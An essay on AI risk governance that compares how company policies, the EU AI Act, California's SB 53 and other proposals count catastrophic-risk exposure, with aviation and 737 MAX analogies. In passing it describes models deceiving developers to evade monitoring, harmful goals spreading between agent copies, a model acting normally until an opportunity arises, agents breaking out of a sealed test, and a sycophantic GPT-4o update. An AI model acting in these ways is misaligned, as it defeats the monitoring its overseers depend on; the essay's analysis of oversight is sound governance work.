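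California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it is excluded, so a developer could lawfully leave an alarming test result out of its incident count.

Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risk without the thresholds that SB 53 sets, and the company addresses the law's requirements in other documents. A company can therefore keep two counts at once, each with a different definition of the harm.

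Maheshwari and colleagues propose a simpler rule. Whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. This rule would cover a substantially more capable model even if the developer didn't consider it riskier, and deployment itself would trigger the report. Anthropic's rule depends on a finding of higher risk, a judgment about which the developer has the most reason to be optimistic.

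### One per cent a month

The instruments so far don't limit the total risk, but the AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly cap on the existential risk each frontier company could add (1% in the example), as judged by outside assessors. Gan lists the cap as the last of the group's four options for slowing AI development. The others are a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research (70% and 25% in the example), and a rule that companies do AI research only with models that are nine months old. An inspector could check those three by looking at how a company uses its chips and models, while enforcing the cap requires assessors to estimate the risk itself.

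The unit is a company-month. Everything the company does in that month counts towards the limit, including training, testing, internal use and all its public models, so nobody has to decide whether an update is a new model.

The cap allows a risk of about 11% over a year, as in Gan's worked example. Limiting the yearly risk to 1% would require a monthly cap of about 0.084%.

| Time at a cap of 1% a month | Risk allowed |
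|---|---|
| One company, one year | 11% |
| One company, 18 months | 17% |
| One company, 30 months | 26% |
| One company, five years | 45% |
| Five companies, one year | 45% |

(The last row assumes that each company's hazard adds to the others'.)

The example developer's invented risk of 0.2% a year is about 0.017% a month. It could grow sixtyfold before it reached the cap.

The table also shows that a slower developer may take on more total risk. In Gan's scenario, reaching the most capable models takes 18 months at full speed and at most 30 with a year's delay, and the extra year raises the permitted total from 17% to 26%. The actual risk may be much lower than this maximum. In one plan, the company devotes all its computing power to safety research before following its original path of development. Gan puts that plan's total risk at 8% in the worst case that still meets both the cap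 and the deadline.

A monthly cap would also affect how a company divides up its progress. Suppose a new generation carries a step hazard of 3%, all in the month when the company trains the model, which would break the cap. Three smaller models in successive months, each with a step hazard of 1%, would comply if the company added no other risk in those months, but the total would still be about 3%. The total would be lower if the company learned enough from the first model to make the next two safer, which is the main reason to spread out the steps.

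Staying under the cap could be very hard for the most capable systems. Without safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would have a hazard about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. That would take about 17 months if all computing power went to safety research and each halving took 2.9 months. These numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments about the danger.

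The assessors would have little evidence to use. By the 3/n rule, it would take 300 months, or 25 years, without an incident to show with 95% confidence that a company's monthly risk was below 1%, and the company would have changed greatly by then. The assessors would have to rely on the kind of argument that Anthropic makes in its Risk Reports. Anthropic describes these as quantifying risk across its deployed models, but it gives its overall ratings in words. Readers can't tell whether "low" means that Anthropic believes the risk is below 1% a month, and they can't add twelve months of "low" together to get a yearly risk.

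### The instruments compared

The versions of company policies in the table are those described above, with Anthropic's old triggers for comparison.

| Instrument | Unit | What starts a new assessment | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Amount of progress | Four times the effective compute, or six months of later improvements | Smaller changes until the next trigger |
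| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Whole company over three to six months | The calendar; a significantly more capable public model; a significantly riskier internal one | Internal models that Anthropic doesn't judge significantly riskier |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Deployment | A new frontier model; a much more capable internal agent; new conditions of use; an unexpected jump in capability | Updates that change behaviour but not capability |
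| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Model version | First external deployment; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or performance | Models after retirement or replacement by a more capable one |
| EU AI Act, guidelines and Code | Pretraining run and all that follows from it | Release; a material change to the safety case; six months, for the most capable models | Research before release; purely internal use that isn't essential to a product |
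| California's SB 53 (New York's law is similar) | Deployment, plus a regular summary of internal risk | A new or substantially modified model; every three months for internal use | Changes that the developer doesn't consider substantial |
| AI Futures Project's cap | Company-month | Every month | Harm short of an existential catastrophe |

The example developer's year has 2 generations, 8 releases and 24 checkpoints. The EU would count 2 models, provided each generation has its own pretraining run. Under Anthropic's policy, the developer would produce 2 to 4 company reports. In California, it would publish 2 to 8 transparency reports, depending on which changes it called substantial, and send 4 summaries on the usual schedule. The cap would count 12 company-months. None of these rules would automatically give the 16 unreleased checkpoints their own entries.

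### Two test cases

Suppose a developer changes a public model without renaming it. The new version is no more capable, but its disposition is slightly worse. Now suppose the developer builds a model more capable than any it has released and uses it only internally.

| Instrument | Unnamed update to a public model | More capable internal-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Waits for the next Risk Report | Analysis within 30 days of a finding of significantly higher risk |
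| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Probably no new assessment | Assessment if it is a significant agent and a substantial advance |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Probably no new assessment | Safety case review if it reaches certain levels and use is large-scale |
| EU AI Act, guidelines and Code | Same model; new report if the change undermines the safety case | Depends on whether the use is essential to a product |
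| California's SB 53 | New report only if the developer calls the change substantial | No public report; a summary goes to the state |
| AI Futures Project's cap | Counts at once, if assessors know of it | Counts at once, if assessors know of it |

The companies' own rules are worst at catching unnamed updates, because their triggers are mostly gains in capability. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more flattering, which tests of hacking or biology don't detect. The EU's Code comes closest to covering such updates, because signatories must keep propensities under review. But a company updates its report only if it has grounds to think its safety case has weakened, and OpenAI expected the update to be subtle. If OpenAI had been a signatory then, it might have seen no reason to write anything before release.

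Whether the internal model is covered depends on how the developer describes it. If Anthropic used Model 2 for large-scale, fully autonomous research, its policy would automatically cover the model. If people directed most of the work, Anthropic would first have to find that the risk was significantly higher than before. Model 2 is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so it might not have met that test, though Anthropic can include such a model voluntarily. A developer that chose not to could use a model like this for months without publishing anything about it. In California, the only regular notice of the risk would be a confidential summary to the state.

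## How far apart are the totals, and which unit suits which decision?

Those rules settle when a developer has to assess its risk, but nobody could use them to work out a yearly total. For the example developer, the totals so far run from 0.1% to 23%. The table sets them side by side and adds a row for model-months. The developer spaces its 8 releases evenly through the year and retires none of them before it ends, so they serve six months each on average, or 48 model-months altogether. (The count leaves out models from earlier years.)

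| Unit and count | All exposures share one danger | Middle case | All exposures are independent | What the gap depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 generations | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.2% | Whether both inherit a flaw from the same training method |
| 8 releases | 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.8% | How often an update changes the disposition |
| 24 checkpoints | 0.1% | 0.42% | 2.4% | How often an update changes the disposition |
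| 48 model-months | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.48% | Whether a quiet first month clears the later ones |
| 262.8 million agent-hours | 0.1% | 2% | 23% | Whether copies misbehave for a common reason |

(All figures are illustrations. The hazard is 0.1% per new disposition in the first three rows, 0.01% per model-month in the fourth and, on average, one in a billion per agent-hour in the last.)

The middle cases use different assumptions. For generations, half of the hazard comes from a flaw that both generations share. For releases and checkpoints, each generation is a fresh draw, and each later update has a 0.1 probability of a redraw. For model-months, each of the 8 models has its own danger, which appears in the first month or never. For agent-hours, the agents do 20 kinds of work, each with its own chance of bringing out something harmful.

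Within a row, only the assumption about dependence changes. That change doubles the total for generations, but multiplies it by 24 for checkpoints and by about 230 for agent-hours. A coarse unit is therefore more useful when nobody knows how much the exposures have in common, because its total depends less on the assumption. However, it does not reflect growth in the number of agents.

Some assumptions would give totals that are not in the table. If dispositions drifted towards worse ones at the rate assumed earlier, the total for independent checkpoints would rise from 2.4% to 8.5%. If a harmful goal spread between copies, the total for a shared disposition would rise from 0.1% to 0.36%.

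### A combined account

The first three rows leave out time in service, and the model-month row leaves out the danger of making something new. Gan adds step hazard to state hazard, and a developer can do the same with simple counts:

total hazard = draws × hazard per draw + model-months × hazard per model-month

In a single line of descent with a redraw probability of 0.1, the 24 checkpoints amount to an average of 3.3 draws. At 0.1% each, the draws contribute 0.33%. The 48 model-months, at 0.01% each, contribute 0.48%, so the total hazard is 0.81%.

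| Change in the year | Draws | Step part | Model-months | State part | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 0.33% | 48 | 0.48% | 0.81% |
| 48 checkpoints instead of 24 | 5.7 | 0.57% | 48 | 0.48% | 1.05% |
| Twice the time in service | 3.3 | 0.33% | 96 | 0.96% | 1.29% |
| Both | 5.7 | 0.57% | 96 | 0.96% | 1.53% |

(All figures are illustrations.)

Keeping four models from the previous year running throughout this one would double time in service from 48 to 96 model-months without any new releases.

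The developer can use this account to compare the two dangers. One more checkpoint adds 0.1 × 0.1%, or 0.01%, to the risk, the same as one more month of service. The developer could make up for testing an extra checkpoint inside the company by retiring an old model a month earlier. With a redraw probability of 0.5, the extra checkpoint would add as much risk as five months of service.

The sum is right only if each danger is counted in one part. A danger belongs in the step part if it was already in the weights when training finished, and in the state part if something later brings it about, such as a new tool, a rare slip or a goal that spreads between copies. If the developer enters 0.33% for bad dispositions, then divides the same 0.33% by 48 model-months to get a monthly rate of about 0.007%, it counts one danger twice and its total will be 0.66% instead of 0.33%. This is easy to do by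 accident, because a monthly rate estimated from incidents in service will include incidents that a bad disposition caused.

A constant monthly rate can also overstate the state part. If the 0.01% comes from a shared disposition, that disposition would appear within days in a large fleet, so each of the 8 models adds the 0.01% only once, in its first month. The state part is then 0.08%, not 0.48%. The developer could check this by comparing incidents in first months with those in later months. If nearly all of them fall in the first month, multiplying by the length of service is a mistake.

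### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators have been choosing units for much longer. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls a failure catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The FAA requires each such failure to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type. Its probability must be on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

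According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a European advisory text on the same standard, regulators started from a total target of one in 10 million per flight hour and divided it equally among the possible catastrophic failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the assumed number of failures as 100 for a typical large aircraft, which leaves one in a billion for each. The risk allowed therefore depends on how engineers divide up the possible failures, and a designer who listed one failure as ten would get ten times the allowance.

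Even a tiny hourly probability adds up over the hours a fleet flies. If 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 432 million hours in total. A single failure exactly at the limit would have a 35% chance of occurring at least once in that time. If all 100 failures were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be about 43. The FAA says that the numbers are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen. It also tells manufacturers to check any assumption that failures are independent.

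Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, restate the limit as one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft-years. That conversion assumes an aircraft flies every hour of the year. For one that flies 3,000 hours a year, the figure would be about 333,000 aircraft-years.

If the example developer held its agents to one harmful act per billion agent-hours, it would meet the aviation number. If the hours were independent, it would still have a 23% chance of at least one such act each year, because its agents work as many hours in 20 months as the whole fleet flies in 30 years. To reduce that chance to 0.2%, it would need a rate about 130 times lower.

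### The forecast for the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The final report on the aircraft by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the FAA's risk analysis of 3 December. The FAA forecast that, if Boeing did not fix MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. That is about one crash every two years, even after allowing for the emergency instructions the FAA had sent to pilots.

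The same forecast looks very different over shorter stretches of exposure.

| Exposure | Forecast |
|---|---|
| One flight hour | About 3.5 in 100 million |
| One aircraft for a year | About 1 in 9,600 |
| 400 aircraft for eight months | About a 3% chance of a crash |
| 4,800 aircraft for 30 years | About 15 crashes |

(The first three rows are arithmetic from the last one. They assume 3,000 flight hours a year and the same hazard for every aircraft.)

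The third row is roughly the decision the FAA faced, since it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The last row concerns the separate question of whether the design was acceptable permanently. The aircraft kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months after the first crash, bringing the fleet to 387. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed.

At the forecast rate, the chance of a second crash in those five months was a little over 1%, so the crash is some evidence that the rate was too low. One possible reason is the FAA's assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS went wrong. The committee thought this far too optimistic, since one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, and FAA guidance assumes four. If the FAA had assumed that 1 crew in 10 would fail, the lifetime forecast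 would have been about 150 crashes. In its 2024 guide, the FAA says that it is not currently feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors numerically.

Choosing the right exposure would not have corrected that assumption or ensured that the right people saw the forecast. The committee could not establish which of the FAA's senior leaders knew of the forecast, and the official in charge of aviation safety said he was not familiar with the details. FlightGlobal reported that the committee released the analysis on 11 December, nine months after the second crash.

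Flight hours may not have been the best unit for this danger, either. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff. If a fault occurs mainly during the climb after takeoff, the hazard depends more on the number of flights than on their length. Similarly, a hazard that comes from how an agent's run begins depends on the number of runs.

### Matching the unit to the decision

| Decision | Unit that suits it | What else to check |
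|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve an update | New disposition | Amount of training since the last full audit |
| How much monitoring to provide | Agent-hour, weighted by access | Time between checks |
| When to retire a model | Model-month | Hours of use and what replaces the model |
| Which company adds more risk | Company-year | Whether the companies define the harm alike |
| How much risk the public bears | Calendar year, over all companies | Flaws that several companies' models share |

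**Approving an update.** When an updated model replaces its predecessor and does the same work, the numbers of model-months and agent-hours stay the same, so a count in either unit would show no added risk. The new danger is that the update has changed the model's disposition, so evidence about how much training the model received, and on what, is more useful for this decision than any forecast of use.

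**Sizing monitoring.** The amount of monitoring a developer needs grows with activity, even if the chance of a bad disposition doesn't. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm once in 100,000 agent-hours. The example developer would get about 2,600 false alarms a year, or 50 a week, which happens to match the number of flagged sessions Anthropic's researchers were reviewing by hand in August 2026. With 300,000 agents there would be 500 a week, and the developer would need ten times as many reviewers or a better monitor.

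The interval between checks matters as well. Aircraft makers have to consider hidden faults, which do no harm until something else fails. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault arises four times in a million hours and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. The chance that it is present can then reach 0.4%, above the 0.1% limit. Checking every 250 hours would bring that chance down to the limit.

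The same arithmetic applies to a goal that spreads between copies. If such a goal starts to spread once in 100 billion agent-hours and the example developer inspects its agents' shared files every 1,000 hours, the chance that the fleet is affected just before an inspection is 0.03%. With daily inspections, it is about 0.0007%. More frequent inspections or audits help only if they can detect the goal or disposition in question.

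**Comparing companies.** Suppose one company makes a new generation and follows it with 15 point releases, while another makes two new generations and no point releases. At a redraw probability of 0.1, the first makes 2.5 draws and the second makes 2, for step hazards of 0.25% and 0.2%. Counting releases instead gives 16 against 2, which makes the first company look eight times as dangerous. The second may well be more dangerous if it runs more agents with wider access. A fair comparison needs each company's yearly total, calculated the same way and for the same kind of harm.

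**Judging the risk to the public.** The public is exposed to every company at once, so the total risk can grow as companies are added, even if each stays within its own limit. Gan starts from an industry-wide ceiling of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. A year at the industry ceiling would carry a 45% risk of catastrophe. If three more companies arrived and each received the same allowance, the industry ceiling would double.

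Any total also needs a stated period. Gan's 75% covers only the time until AI dominates top human experts, on the assumption that the danger ends there. If state hazard continues afterwards, a person who expects to live for decades faces a risk above 75%.

For this decision, Murray and colleagues propose estimating yearly harm by multiplying how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, the probability that it runs to completion, and the harm it would do. The result might be 90% confidence that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year, which a government can compare with other dangers and with its own limit. They point out that current company frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities and not for the risk itself. They also argue that a numerical forecast is easier to prove wrong than a word such as "significantly". If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and none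 appears, somebody can find the error.

Their method is more developed for misuse than for misalignment. They have mostly tested it on AI-assisted hacking, where they can start from known attackers and past losses. For loss of control, experts would have to supply nearly every number.

### Merging, renaming and splitting

Once a count has consequences, a developer has a reason to keep it low. The table shows how the example developer could lower its count in each unit.

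| Unit | What the developer does | Effect on its figures | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Gives its second generation a point-release number | 2 becomes 1 | None |
| Release | Ships its 6 point releases under old names | 8 becomes 2 | None |
| Checkpoint | Merges updates and puts only 8 models into use | 24 becomes 8 | 0.33% becomes about 0.30% |
| Model-month | Sells its models in pairs, each pair as one product | 48 becomes 24 | None |
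| Run | Splits every task into ten runs | Incidents per run fall tenfold | None |
| Agent-hour | Counts time spent waiting, if only a fifth of the time is work | Incidents per hour fall fivefold | None |

(All figures are illustrations.)

Merging updates reduces the risk slightly, because a disposition that comes and goes between two models in use never does harm. But a merged update contains more training, so it is more likely to change the disposition. In the example, a redraw probability of 0.1 for each small update becomes about 0.29 for each merged one. Merging therefore reduces the risk by only about 8%, even though it cuts the count by two thirds.

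If a rule exempts small changes, a developer could avoid it by splitting one large update into a series of small ones, each below the threshold. Choices like these don't require bad faith. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o through five major updates, and a company might split tasks into shorter runs simply because they are easier to restart.

Totals that don't depend on how a developer names or divides its updates are harder to distort. If a developer reports all the fine-tuning compute it has used since the last full audit, the figure is the same whether it shipped one update or ten, and renaming the model does not reset it. Total capability gained and time agents spend acting have the same advantage. A developer could still measure any of these in a flattering way, so it is safer for someone else to define them.

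### Two proposals from 2026

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from Basel III, the international rules that made banks hold more capital against riskier assets after the 2008 financial crisis. Mehta's scheme covers models that companies use internally and gives each one a score, Effective Compute-at-Risk:

score = C × A × R

C is the effective training compute, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with a higher score needs more testing, auditing and restriction.

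Mehta gives the example of an invented model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. About 400 researchers use it, and it can write to a pipeline that feeds the company's production systems. It has wide access to tools but cannot release code by itself. Mehta sets A at 0.70 and R at 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10^25. Because the company disclosed the model's tool access only in part, Mehta then uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10^25, above the example's threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. The model loses access to the pipeline until independent auditors have examined it, so a company that withheld information would face tighter controls.

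Testing counts towards the controls as well. The model has had 1,680 hours of attempts to break its safeguards, but Mehta gives less weight to hours from testers who work for the company or have limited access. The weighted total is 588 hours, below the example's minimum of 1,000.

The score ranks models by how much damage they could do if misaligned. It is not a probability, so nobody can add it up over a year or compare it with a limit of 1% a month. Because the scales are relative, a model's score can also change when the model does not. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, Mehta's example model would drop from 0.70 to 0.35 on autonomy and its score would halve. A model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so it would score close to zero. Mehta adds a small minimum for highly capable models, which seems necessary after OpenAI's agents broke out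 of a test that was supposed to be sealed.

The company could avoid the strictest tier here too by splitting the deployment. If it divided the example model's reach among five separate deployments with 0.05 each, each would score about 1.3 × 10^25, well short of that tier. The sum would still be 6.4 × 10^25, so the regulator would need to add up all deployments of the same weights.

Mehta expects companies to game the scores, as banks did when they chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor, so a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard calculation. For AI, Mehta suggests using standard tables for autonomy and reach, publishing both the company's own score and the standard one, and having outsiders audit the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

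Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use a period of time as the unit. They define risk as the expected harm from an AI system over a stated period and divide it among the system's data, hardware and models, each with its own budget. Their system monitors everything the AI receives and does, predicts what should come next and treats deviations as evidence about which part has become riskier. It can then intervene, for example by restricting the AI's computing power or switching it to another model. It aims to keep all three risks within budget for the next T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of a breach.

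Under this scheme, an update changes a running estimate and doesn't count as a new exposure, so a developer gains nothing by renaming or splitting releases as long as the records show which version was running. The length of the period still matters a great deal. If δ is 1% and the period is a day, a system that just meets the target every day has a 97% chance of at least one breach in a year, assuming the days are independent, compared with 1% if the period is a year.

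Banerjee and Raju's proof that the system stays within budget requires certain conditions, including well-calibrated estimates of the chance of a breach. Calibrating those estimates would be very difficult for a catastrophe that has never happened. The method also relies on observing surprising behaviour and assumes no access to a model's internal workings, so it would have nothing to learn from if the model behaved normally until it found a good opportunity. Banerjee and Raju describe the three-way division of risk as an approximation and do not claim that the causes are independent.

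The two proposals need very different data. Mehta's score would require a company to disclose its training compute, the tools each model can use, the number of users and the systems that depend on each model's output. A regulator could collect most of that on a form but would need auditors to verify it.

Banerjee and Raju's approach requires a complete log of interactions, the version and settings behind each one, and records of past misbehaviour with evidence of its cause. It also requires the power to intervene while the system is running. A developer could supply all this for its own agents, but would find it harder with customers who expect privacy. Nobody has the logs for a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines, and nobody can measure its reach.
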